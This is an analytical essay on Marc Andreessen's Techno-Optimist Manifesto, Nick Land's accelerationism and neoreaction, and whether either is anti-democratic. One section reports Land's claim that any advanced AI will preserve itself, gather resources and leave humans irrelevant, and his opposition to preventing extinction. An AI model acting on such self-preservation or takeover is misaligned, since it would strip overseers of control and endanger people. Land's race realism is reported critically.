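# Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto, Nick Land and the charge of anti-democratic ideology

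## Nick Land, neoreaction and Andreessen before October 2023

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist. In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay praising technology, markets and economic growth. It lists the English philosopher Nick Land among its "patron saints" and takes from him the idea of a "techno-capital machine". Land has also written at length against democracy. Critics therefore read the manifesto as reactionary, while defenders read it as a case for growth that borrows only a phrase from Land. Much of the disagreement is about whether Land's theory of technology can be separated from his politics.

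Andreessen helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, as a student at the University of Illinois, and in 1994 he co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought the web to a mass audience. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. The firm owns stakes in many AI and cryptocurrency companies, including OpenAI and the crypto exchange Coinbase, so it has a direct interest in how governments regulate both industries. For most of his career Andreessen backed Democrats for president, from Bill Clinton in the 1990s to Hillary Clinton in 2016, though he supported Mitt Romney in 2012. He did not endorse Donald Trump until 2024, after the manifesto.

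### Techno-capital

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998 and co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a small group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. His best-known text of those years reads more like science fiction than a philosophy paper and asserts far more than it argues, but it does contain a theory.

Land begins *Meltdown* (1994) in the Renaissance, when new habits of calculation and ocean-going trade together set off a commercial boom. In his account, technology and commerce have sped each other up ever since, in a self-improving loop he calls a "technocapital singularity". The loop breaks up the social order and eventually produces markets that can manufacture intelligence. Politicians notice late and try to control it. Land calls everything people use to keep control, from governments to the family, the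 "Human Security System", and he expects it to fail.

In Land's account, capitalists do not control this process either. Investors profit from it only as long as they obey the rule of maximum profit, and he thinks they lost control of the system in the late nineteenth century. He sees both fascism and social democracy as attempts to regain control of it. He describes human beings as "a problem, drag" for capital and writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

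Park MacDougald explains the mechanism more plainly in *The Darkness Before the Right*, a long essay on Land. A firm that declines to build better machines loses to one that builds them, and the same is true of states. Better machines then help people design still better ones. Nobody has to intend this outcome or can prevent it, because anyone who stops loses to those who continue. Land compares campaigns to halt AI with a church council's attempt in 1139 to ban the use of crossbows against Christians.

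The competitive pressure is real, and many economists would recognise it, but the forecast failed. *Meltdown* lists dates at which the process accelerates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980 and so on to 2011. Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one, so the series converges on 2012. Governments were still in place after that year.

In his 1994 text, Land scorned "top-down" solutions, linked philosophy itself to despotism and announced a "convergent anti-authoritarianism" aimed at every form of government. He did not propose a dictatorship. He also quoted the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had asked in 1972 whether revolutionaries should push the market further instead of withdrawing from it, and "accelerate the process". That passage is a main source of accelerationism, the view that technological and economic change should go faster; its versions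 differ on who or what benefits. Some of Land's predictions were common in the 1990s. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* describes a television documentary from that decade in which he said that technology was flattening social hierarchies, a claim *Wired* regularly made at the time.

### The case against elections

Land later moved to Shanghai, where his politics changed. In 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment* in ten instalments on a city magazine's website. The blogger Malcolm Pollack noticed that December that they had gone from the site (*Darker*, 2012), but copies survive. The series gave a second name to neoreaction, a school of thought whose followers reject democracy and want states run like companies. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* identifies Land and Curtis Yarvin as neoreaction's two main representatives. Yarvin, an American programmer and a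 friend of Andreessen's, blogged as "Mencius Moldbug".

Land begins by arguing that candidates win by promising voters things at public expense, so thrifty candidates lose and, over enough elections, disappear. He then relies on the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who compared elected leaders with kings. A king treats the country as his own property and has reason to preserve its value, while an elected leader has the use of it for only a few years. Whatever the leader leaves in the treasury passes to opponents who may use it against him, so he does best to spend it first. Voters let him, because they share in the proceeds and because debt and inflation hide the cost.

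Economists use "time preference" for how much more people value having something now than having it later. Land equates civilisation with a falling time preference and thinks democracy raises it, so he sees democracy as nearly the opposite of civilisation. His example is Greece in the euro crisis, where borrowing at German interest rates had hidden the real cost of government spending from voters. He concludes that no election can reverse the growth of the state, because a majority would have to vote against its own benefits.

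For Land, if voting cannot mend the state, the alternative is to leave it. He contrasts "exit" with "voice", terms that the economist Albert Hirschman had made familiar. Voice means taking part in collective decisions and accepting what the majority decides, while exit means taking oneself and one's money elsewhere, which requires nobody else's agreement and punishes bad government directly. Land quotes with approval the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

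Land mostly relays Yarvin's ideas about what should replace democracy. Yarvin believes nobody can abolish sovereign power or limit it with a constitution, because whoever holds the power decides what the constitution means. So he thinks the best anyone can do is make its ownership explicit. A state would become a company that owns a country. Its shareholders would elect a board, the board would hire a chief executive, and residents would be customers who could not vote but would be free to leave. Yarvin's closest precedents are the Prussia of Frederick the Great and, more recently, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai.

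The plan first requires finding out who holds power now, so that the new company can buy them out with shares. Yarvin says the universities, press and civil service, which he calls the Cathedral, rule in place of elected governments. Land adopts Yarvin's whole account, which traces the Cathedral's belief in equality and progress back to English and New England Puritanism and so treats it as a religion whose followers don't recognize it as one.

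In his own, shorter list of reforms, he proposes replacing representative democracy with "constitutional republicanism" or something "still more extreme", cutting government to core functions, restoring gold and silver money, and abolishing central banking. He adds that none of this will happen without a catastrophe.

MacDougald points out that mainstream scholars such as Mancur Olson and James Buchanan had described how interest groups and officials exploit elected governments, so parts of Land's diagnosis are respectable. But Land compares democracies as they are with autocracies at their best, and MacDougald objects that authoritarian governments do not appear to be any more stable. Policy has not moved steadily to the left either. Public spending has risen as a share of the economy over a century, but the trends in top tax rates, executive pay and union membership do not fit that pattern.

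A half-joking table in *The Dark Enlightenment* credits "authoritarian capitalism" with growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year and social democracy with 3 per cent at most, but it puts communist tyranny, where the people have no voice either, at about zero. On Land's own figures, then, getting rid of elections does not produce growth, which would have to come from markets and the freedom to leave. But if no constitution can bind a sovereign, as Yarvin holds, it is hard to see what would oblige a company-state to let its most profitable residents go.

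### Race

Seven of the ten instalments form what Land calls a digression on race. He does not endorse white nationalism, which he calls a "black hole", and he mocks its antisemitism. But he presents human inequality as an obvious fact that only religious dogma conceals, with intelligence as its most troublesome dimension. He also allows that heredity may help explain why East Asian cities are safer than American ones.

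This material is more closely tied to the argument about exit than the word "digression" implies. Land's main American example of people leaving without arguing is "white flight", the move of white residents out of racially mixed cities, which he calls "all exit and no voice" and the "spontaneous impulse of dark enlightenment". His views have not softened since. Matthew d'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land professes "race realism" and rejects the postwar ethical order on the ground that ethnic groups differ in their average traits.

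In the last instalment, Land drops the subject as trivial and looks ahead to a "bionic horizon", beyond which a population can no longer be told apart from its technology. He cites the biologist John H. Campbell, who imagined small elites engineering themselves into a new species. Land had explored the same theme in *Meltdown* eighteen years earlier.

### Whether the theory and the politics separate

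Readers of Land disagree about how his early work relates to his later politics. McKenzie Wark, in Verso Books' *On Nick Land* (2017), resists reading the later positions back into the early work. MacDougald thinks that Land never gave up his vision of where capitalism leads, and that the politics exists to protect it. He shows that other neoreactionaries use "the Cathedral" to mean the professors and journalists who shape opinion, while Land uses it more broadly, for every political effort to restrain the techno-capital process, including the welfare state.

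Both readings are partly right. Land's 1994 theory is descriptive, so a person can accept it and want the opposite of what Land wants. Marxists, for example, have long called capitalism an inhuman system that runs by itself, but they conclude that people should bring it under collective control. The theory also doesn't lead to a state with shareholders and a chief executive, because according to the theory, techno-capital would dissolve that government too. The theory becomes political once somebody adds that the process ought to continue. Any body able to stop the process, including an elected legislature, is then an obstacle.

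Land still holds both views, with some changes of emphasis. In an October 2025 interview with Monica Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he said that he likes liberalism, by which he means an English tradition of law, custom and decentralised power, and that he fears mass immigration will destroy it. He also said that acceleration "isn't progress" and that the only agency left to people is to cooperate with what is happening instead of resisting it.

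Land's view of AI remains bleak, though he would not accept that word. d'Ancona describes him arguing that any advanced system will seek to preserve itself, gather resources and increase its own intelligence, whatever task its makers gave it, and that people will end up irrelevant. MacDougald took Land's forecast to mean human extinction. Mind Matters (2026), discussing an essay by Vincent Lê, likewise reports that Land regards capitalism as uniquely suited to bringing about human extinction, with an artificial superintelligence to follow. Many people who worry about AI share the prediction of extinction, but Land is unusual in opposing attempts to prevent it.

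### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's essay on AI

Land's vocabulary reached Silicon Valley in a more optimistic form through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with few restraints. It began in 2022, and that July the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posting as "Beff Jezos", and a pseudonymous co-author, "bayeslord", set out its tenets in a newsletter post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members often urge caution about advanced AI.

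Verdon and his co-author kept the word "technocapital" and the idea of a process with its own direction. They left out the company-state and replaced Land's horror with an optimism drawn from physics. In their view, life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing energy, and a growing civilisation continues the trend. But they disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, which puts them closer to Land on human survival than their tone suggests. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile in 2023.

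That June he had published his own essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which argues that AI will extend human intelligence in almost every field, and that software has no goals of its own and so no motive to kill anyone. He likens the campaign for regulation to Prohibition, when bootleggers profited from a ban that sincere reformers had won, and warns of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He wants large companies, startups and open-source developers to be free to build AI. Andreessen takes the opposite view from Land on whether machines will escape human control, the question that matters most to Land.

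### Three meanings of "anti-democratic"

People who call Andreessen or Land anti-democratic can mean quite different things, and evidence for one charge may be no evidence for another.

The plainest meaning of "anti-democratic" is rejecting popular rule in principle. Yarvin's company-state is an example because its residents would have no vote, and he intends that as an improvement.

A person may also accept elections and still want to remove technology from the control of elected governments. Land's position on AI is an example, since he counts any political brake on the techno-capital process as an enemy, even one that a majority supports. This goes further than urging a parliament to regulate AI lightly or leave it alone, which does not deny the parliament's authority to decide.

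The remaining meaning is using wealth to gain political power that others lack. Thiel, who according to d'Ancona funded JD Vance's rise, is an example. Such a donor does not need to oppose democracy in theory and may sincerely believe in elections. The complaint is that he has far more influence over them than a citizen with one vote, and it applies to large donors in both American parties.

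## What the manifesto argues and what it takes from Land

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on the website of his firm, a16z, on 16 October. It runs to about 5,200 words in 15 short parts and uses the phrase "We believe" more than a hundred times. Many paragraphs are a single sentence, and Andreessen seldom defends one before moving to the next, so readers have to piece the argument together themselves. a16z still promotes the essay, and in January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the two answer listeners' questions about it.

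### The argument

Andreessen believes that everything good follows from economic growth. He writes that a society that stops growing turns to infighting and eventually collapses. He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, so only technology can keep growth going for ever.

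Andreessen thinks markets direct technology best. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and that no central planner could gather it. Prices make that knowledge usable. Entrepreneurs can tell from a high price that people want something, and they compete to supply it more cheaply.

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine. A new technology lowers prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and the new demand pays for more workers, machines and inventions. He thinks this cycle never has to stop because human wants are endless. AI and abundant energy would speed it up until physical goods were as cheap as pencils and the planet could hold 50 billion people or more. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate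 propulsion of technological development", and its purpose is to keep the cycle going.

This leads to his harshest claim, that deaths are "a form of murder" if they would have been prevented by AI that was held back. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI will cost lives. By this reasoning, people who want to slow it are in the grip of enemy ideas, though he says they are not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" and lists a dozen names for it, including "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction), "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that deal with fraud and abuse on internet platforms.

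### Growth and regulation

Economists would accept much of the first step. Their standard way of accounting for growth is

g_Y = α·g_K + (1 − α)·g_L + g_A

where g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital (machines and buildings) and labour, α is capital's share of income, and g_A is whatever growth remains. Andreessen leaves capital out of his three sources, but this does his case little harm. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so in the long run output per person depends on g_A. Economists usually call g_A technology, but they calculate it as a remainder. It also picks up anything else that lets the same people and machines produce more, such as better management or more reliable courts.

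So even if Andreessen is right that only technology sustains growth, it does not follow that governments should leave technology alone, because the effect of regulation depends on the rule. Limits on housebuilding probably reduce growth. Air-safety rules may well increase it, since few people would board aeroplanes that crashed as often as they did in the 1930s. Patents are also a government intervention, and they are meant to encourage invention.

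Several of Andreessen's examples involve substantial government support. He praises President Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. He cites the internet as a product of invention, and it grew out of a US defence research project. He also helped write Mosaic at a university centre partly funded by federal grants. He welcomes market wealth as the way to pay for basic research, welfare and defence, so he accepts some role for the state.

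Hayek's point about knowledge is a good argument against planning a whole economy from the centre, but a much weaker one against a safety rule. Prices reflect what buyers want and what sellers have to pay for, but not damage to anyone else, such as a person living downwind of a factory. Hayek himself made an exception for factory smoke.

Andreessen also writes that 300 years of history prove that technology drives wages up. Technology has raised wages over the whole period, but sometimes only after a long delay. In Britain between the 1780s and the 1840s, output per worker rose much faster than wages. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had criticised the belief in automatic progress before Andreessen's essay appeared.

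### The 50:1 figure

Citing the economist William Nordhaus, Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the economic value it creates and that the other 98% goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus did reach roughly that number. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of his paper, gives 2.2% for American businesses outside farming over the postwar period, which makes the ratio nearer 45 to 1. He estimates that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and that their share shrinks as competitors catch up. If a new machine tool is worth $100 million a year, its maker earns $7 million in the first year, less in the second and eventually almost nothing, while customers go on saving money. Over the life of the invention, the maker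 keeps about 2.2% of the gain.

Nordhaus estimated how companies and their customers divide the gains from higher productivity. He did not subtract harm to third parties, such as pollution, accidents or other damage that nobody pays for. Leaded petrol gave motorists cheap fuel that stopped their engines knocking, but even if its makers kept only a small share of its value, the lead damaged children's brains. Nordhaus knows the problem well, since he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change.

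The 2% is therefore a share of the benefits. It does not measure whether the benefits exceed the damage, which a regulator would want to know. It is also an average across an economy, and a company that dominates its market may keep much more.

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the dot-com boom. "New economy" companies gained about $6 trillion in market value between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this rise would make sense if productivity growth in their sector had jumped from 5% to 15% a year and the companies could keep 90% of the gain. If they kept close to 2%, their shares were far too expensive.

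### The murder claim

The word "murder" has a sound idea behind it. People blame a regulator who approves a drug that kills patients, but they seldom notice the patients who died waiting for a drug that worked. Andreessen counts the deaths caused by delaying a technology but leaves out the deaths that delay can prevent. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up the sedative thalidomide while she asked for more evidence, and the United States escaped most of the birth defects that the drug caused in Europe.

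Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," but whether a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents depends on figures he doesn't give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI driver would save 10,000 lives a year, and six months of testing has a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would kill 60,000 people. The delay would cause 5,000 deaths and prevent 6,000 on average, so the test is worth doing. If the chance of catching the fault were only one in twenty, the delay would prevent 3,000 deaths on average, fewer than it caused.

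Most of the disagreement about AI is over how many people its deployment could kill, and those who worry about existential risk think it could kill everyone. Andreessen's claim that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder therefore depends on his earlier argument that software has no motive to kill, which he does not repeat in the manifesto. Even if he is right, people can use AI to kill, and the only effect on war deaths he counts is the friendly fire AI might prevent. Murder also normally requires an intention to kill, and a regulator who orders tests intends to prevent deaths.

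His list of enemies has a similar weakness. It includes degrowth, whose supporters do oppose growth, but also trust and safety and risk management, which a person can want while believing that everything good depends on growth. Companies pay for trust and safety teams partly because customers leave sites full of fraud, and venture capital firms manage risk whenever they spread their money over many startups.

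### Land's machine, reversed

Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine", but in *Meltdown* Land wrote of a "technocapital singularity". The journalist Max Read, quoted in Observational Epidemiology (2023), objected that Land's term is just "techno-capital" and that Andreessen has him backwards. Besides Land, Andreessen draws on the futurist Ray Kurzweil for the idea of a self-reinforcing loop, citing his claim that technological advances feed on themselves.

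Andreessen contradicts Land on the purpose of the machine. He writes that "It serves us", says it may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and insists that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) traces Land's whole career to one motive, to attack the human habit of supposing that the universe revolves around us. Land would see that habit in Andreessen's idea of a machine that exists to serve people.

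Andreessen may have reversed Land's view knowingly, since he had little reason to deny that the machine is "anti-human" unless he knew that somebody thought it was. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a *New Yorker* article, also reports that he has called Land his "favorite philosopher". Land has not moved towards Andreessen's view since. According to the same article, Land told technology workers at a party in San Francisco that history has a destination but that it is not for humans.

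| | Land | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the process serve? | Itself: "Its only purpose is itself." | Everyone: "All the machines work for us." |
| Do humans steer it? | No. Events move too fast for societies to decide anything. | Yes. People are its masters and should speed it up deliberately. |
| How does it end? | Machine intelligence takes over and nothing human survives. | It never ends. Abundance grows and people settle other planets. |
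| What does he say of democracy? | Committed neoreactionaries regard it as "doom itself" and want "No voice, free exit." | Liberal democracies should be strong. He gives voters no role in directing technology. |

Andreessen is least clear about whether people steer the process. He writes that the spiral "never ends", yet he wants people to push it so that it continues, and he blames bad ideas for stopping nuclear power. He also concedes that people lose some choice when machines make decisions for them, but he thinks abundance more than makes up for this.

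Andreessen and Land both want the process to continue, but Andreessen's reason is that it benefits people. Good evidence that some technology was harming people would therefore give Andreessen, but not Land, a reason to slow it.

### What Andreessen says about democracy

The manifesto uses the word "democracies" three times, all in one paragraph on national strength. There Andreessen writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", while technologically weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. The manifesto never uses the singular "democracy", nor the words "voter", "election", "legislature" or "regulation". The closest it comes to "regulation" is "regulatory capture", which Andreessen names as an enemy.

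The manifesto does not argue against elections. Andreessen lists authoritarianism among his enemies and defends free speech. He writes that technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion", which is very different from Land's writing on race. He attacks experts as "unelected, and unaccountable", which would make little sense if he thought elections conferred no authority. He also wants to win by persuasion, promising to explain to his opponents that their fears are unwarranted and inviting them to join him.

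But elected governments have almost no part in Andreessen's account of how a society should direct technology. Entrepreneurs decide what to build and customers decide what to buy. Politics comes later, as one of the things material abundance makes room for. 404 Media objected that this leaves decisions about deployment to markets, which favour venture capitalists like him. He would answer that markets discipline sellers, and they do, but customers have influence in proportion to what they can spend. Someone harmed by a product he never bought can't punish the seller by buying elsewhere, and the investors who fund AI companies are unelected too.

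The manifesto leaves out legislatures without denying their authority, but its claim about murder makes the omission more serious. If slowing AI is a form of murder, then so is a law that slows it, and it is hard to see how a majority vote could justify that law. This reasoning would remove technology from democratic control, though Andreessen never draws that conclusion. He comes closest on nuclear fusion, where he warns that the ideas that "effectively outlawed fission" will be used against fusion too and adds, "We should not let them." He may only mean that his side should win the argument.

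### The patron saints

Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", which he offers in place of notes and citations. Three are accounts on X: @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, who set out the principles of e/acc, and @PessimistsArc, which collects old panics about new inventions. Another is John Galt, a character in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* who leads a strike of inventors and industrialists against a society that lives off their work.

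Many of the others are economists who favoured free markets, from Adam Smith to Hayek and Milton Friedman. The list also includes scientists and computing pioneers, such as Richard Feynman and Ada Lovelace, and the artist Andy Warhol, whom Andreessen quotes on Coca-Cola. Some names fit badly with a reactionary programme. Bertrand Russell was a socialist who went to jail at 89 over a protest against nuclear weapons, and the economist Brad DeLong worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury.

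Critics can find more support for their charge in other names the manifesto cites. Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist poet whose words Andreessen paraphrases, later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Vilfredo Pareto and James Burnham are known for elite theory, the claim that an organised minority rules every society, including democracies. A person can accept that claim as a description and still prefer elections to the alternatives.

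Russell and Hayek are both among the 56 people on the list, though they took opposite sides on socialism, so a place on it can't mean that Andreessen endorses everything a person wrote. He names about a third of the 56 in the body of the essay. Land appears there once, as the source of the term "techno-capital machine", and Andreessen does not mention Land's politics.

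## How critics and defenders read the manifesto

The first critics focused on the manifesto's list of patron saints. In October 2023, Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* objected to Land because of the Dark Enlightenment and to Filippo Tommaso Marinetti because he helped found Italian fascism. Marinetti launched Futurism, an art movement that celebrated speed, machines and violence, with *The Futurist Manifesto* in 1909. Ten years later he co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, and his Futurist party merged with Mussolini's movement. Vice called picking Marinetti "a choice", since other futurists exist.

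### Marinetti and Land

Andreessen copies three consecutive sentences from one English translation of Marinetti's manifesto, changing a single word out of 34, though he calls this a paraphrase. He replaces "Poetry" with "Technology" in the sentence "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown." Another translation, *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, has "a violent attack on unknown forces" instead. Andreessen credits only "a manifesto of a different time and place" and doesn't name Marinetti until the list at the end.

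Two items further on, Marinetti glorifies war as "the only cure for the world", along with militarism and "contempt for woman". Andreessen borrows none of that. He says the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they draw people who would otherwise raise armies into peaceful work, which is close to the opposite of Marinetti's view. Like Marinetti, he uses the language of conquest, calling techno-optimists "conquerors" and humanity "the apex predator", but in his manifesto they conquer nature and the unknown.

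Defenders can reply that using a thinker's idea doesn't commit anyone to his politics. Left-wing political theorists have drawn for decades on Carl Schmitt, a jurist who joined the Nazi party, without becoming Nazis. The list also includes many liberals. Besides Russell and DeLong, it names Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation who once ran the secretariat of the UN's biodiversity treaty.

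But scholars who cite Schmitt don't usually urge readers to follow him, whereas Andreessen tells his readers to "read the work of these people, and you too will become a Techno-Optimist". Taken literally, this is wrong about Land, who argues that humans will eventually become unnecessary to techno-capital. Andreessen probably didn't mean it literally, but he recommended both men without warning, and a reader who follows his advice will soon come across *The Dark Enlightenment*. The recommendation is good evidence that their politics did not trouble him enough to leave them out, but poor evidence that he shares those politics.

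Neil Chilson, a technology-policy researcher who defends the manifesto, called its Marinetti passage "an unforced error" in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*. He objected less to the association with fascism than to the conflict with another view Andreessen endorses in the manifesto, the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which takes people as they are and improves things at the margin. Chilson sees Marinetti as a case of "high modernism", the political scientist James C. Scott's term for a boundless confidence in mastering nature and human beings. High modernists, in his description, want to raze the past and rebuild society from first principles.

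Vice's account of effective accelerationism is weaker. The article counts Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading funder of effective altruism, among the proponents of the same dogma. It also credits accelerationists with an open letter warning of an AI apocalypse, though they oppose such warnings.

### Elitism

In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Marc Andreessen’s “Techno-Optimist Manifesto” Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* traces the manifesto's ideas to Nietzsche and Hayek and describes them as "the same old right-wing elitism in new packaging".

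The manifesto clearly draws on Nietzsche. Andreessen titles one part "Becoming Technological Supermen" and quotes at length from Nietzsche's portrait of the Last Man, who wants comfort and equality and can't imagine anything greater. He also writes that his opponents suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of weak people who turn their envy into a morality. The charge of *ressentiment* is the most troubling of these borrowings. Someone who opposes an AI system because she may lose her job to it has given a reason. Andreessen treats that reason as a symptom, which relieves him of the need to answer it, and democratic debate works badly when one side treats the other's reasons this way.

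The link to Hayek is looser. Crooked Timber's Henry Farrell, a political scientist, notes that Hayek gave the rich a crucial part in guiding progress. Hayek thought rich people try out new goods and ways of living first, and everyone else gets the successful ones later. Andreessen relies instead on Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, which favours ordinary buyers and sellers over experts.

Other critics focused less on where the ideas came from than on whom they help. In *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson (2023) wrote that this kind of optimism "simply justifies elite power" and encourages indifference to suffering.

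Andreessen thinks the critics have it backwards. He told the policy writer James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that his target was "our elite culture, not our mass culture". He argued that ordinary people like technology, citing as evidence that they keep buying it and that surveys show they trust large technology companies more than most institutions. The elites who dislike it include officials, journalists, academics and activists. He gave the example of SpaceX's Starship rocket, which was then waiting on its launchpad while officials considered the danger to a species of bird. "There was no vote that we're going to make that tradeoff," he said.

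Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously in 1973 and can amend it at any time. Andreessen could fairly complain that agencies apply such laws too slowly or too broadly, but elected representatives did decide that projects should sometimes be delayed to protect wildlife.

Andreessen's evidence about public opinion has a similar gap. People who buy phones may still want rules for AI, just as people who buy cars often support speed limits. An Ipsos survey in November 2023 found that more than 70% of Americans, Republicans and Democrats alike, favoured standards to test AI and ensure its safety. On this question Andreessen was arguing against most of the public as well as the elite. He can try to change the majority's mind without being undemocratic, but he can't also claim to speak for the majority.

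### The creed and its sources

Farrell calls the manifesto, with its refrain of "We believe", an "apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". His more interesting objection is that Hayek is a strange saint for such a religion. Hayek attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", meaning the early nineteenth-century followers of the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon. They wanted scientists and industrialists to reorganise society on rational lines. Farrell compares a claim in one of their journals, that humanity's destiny is "to exploit and modify external nature to its greatest advantage", with Andreessen's boast that "the lightning works for us".

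Farrell admits that the Saint-Simonians glorified the state, while Andreessen glorifies markets. That difference would have mattered greatly to Hayek, because he objected to people who thought they could plan a society, and Andreessen condemns planning as firmly as Hayek did.

Part of the charge still holds. Hayek valued competition because nobody knows in advance what it will discover. Andreessen calls the market "a discovery machine" but also predicts what it will discover, including goods as cheap as pencils and a spiral that never ends. Hayek's argument does not support that confidence. In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen answered that people, including technologists, are "deeply flawed" and that he expects a better world but not a perfect one. This is more modest than the manifesto, where he wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

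Some conservatives disliked the essay too. The American Mind, the Claremont Institute's online magazine, complained that Andreessen argues with imaginary opponents, never specifies what he means by "technology" and neglects dark examples such as nuclear missiles. He does describe technology as "new knowledge, new tools", and he quotes with approval a US atomic energy commissioner who called nuclear weapons a shield in 1953. But that description is broad enough to cover both missiles and vaccines, so his belief that more technology can solve any material problem is no guide to which technologies to build first, or whether to build a particular one at all.

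### Politics

Andreessen describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says that its supporters include people on the left and on the right. The journalist David Meyer disputed this in Fortune a day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). Meyer read the essay as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. He shares Andreessen's wish for abundance and grants that he has "a grain of truth", since a few people do see no good in AI. But he argues that risk management, sustainability and tech ethics are ways for a society to choose its own route to abundance, so Andreessen takes a political position when he declares them enemies.

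The historian Adam Tooze made a related criticism on a Foreign Policy podcast that November. He read the manifesto as an expression of American nationalism and of the interests of a small group of venture capitalists, supported by a view of history that rests on faith.

Andreessen takes sides on public policy throughout the manifesto, though in October 2023 he could reasonably call it non-political if "political" means partisan. He endorses no party in it, and he says that profits and a welfare system for vulnerable people go together. But he opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". He also wants governments to abandon the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should hold back a risky technology until they have good evidence of its safety. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he could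 predict nearly all of a person's political views from their opinion of nuclear power, and that the dispute was really about "the ordering of society".

Meyer is right that the manifesto is political, but that does not make it anti-democratic, since citizens in a democracy argue about policy all the time. Daniel Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, was sceptical of the essay as a whole but found "nothing objectionable" in its paragraph on liberal democracies, though he thought it old news.

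Farrell complains that Andreessen has stripped the politics out of technology. A company can use AI to help its employees, to watch them or to replace them. Following Acemoglu and Johnson, Farrell argues that the choice depends partly on whether workers can organise and find allies. If the disclaimer means that such choices are merely "material", a legislature has no obvious role in making them, though Andreessen never says so.

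### The case for growth

The statistician Nate Silver went through the manifesto claim by claim for his book *On the Edge* (2024). He counted about 108 statements, agreed with 84% of them, and thought most of the others were exaggerations. He also objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival.

Silver's tally is a useful corrective to reviews that treat the whole essay as deranged, but it gives every statement the same weight, though some matter more than others. Almost anybody can agree that "rich is better than poor". The dispute is about a handful of claims, above all that society should speed up AI and that slowing it kills people. Silver's main disagreement with the essay is over these claims.

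The manifesto had more support among business leaders. Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, the investor Steven Sinofsky and Tobias Lütke, a co-founder of the online-shop company Shopify, all praised it. Their praise shows that others shared Andreessen's views, but two of the three had ties to his firm, a16z, which had invested in Coinbase and made Sinofsky a board partner in 2013.

Pethokoukis, who had just published the book *The Conservative Futurist* with an endorsement from Andreessen, said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. Their conversation gives a fuller argument than the manifesto does. It starts from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who separated the effects of a policy that people see from those they don't. For example, everyone can see a nuclear accident, but not the cheap electricity that would have come from reactors companies never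 built.

Andreessen says that American productivity has grown at about half its earlier rate since the late 1960s. He blames the slowdown on sectors where, in his view, society has not allowed innovation. Televisions get better and cheaper every year, while housing, health care and university degrees get more expensive. If those had also become better and cheaper, families would be much richer.

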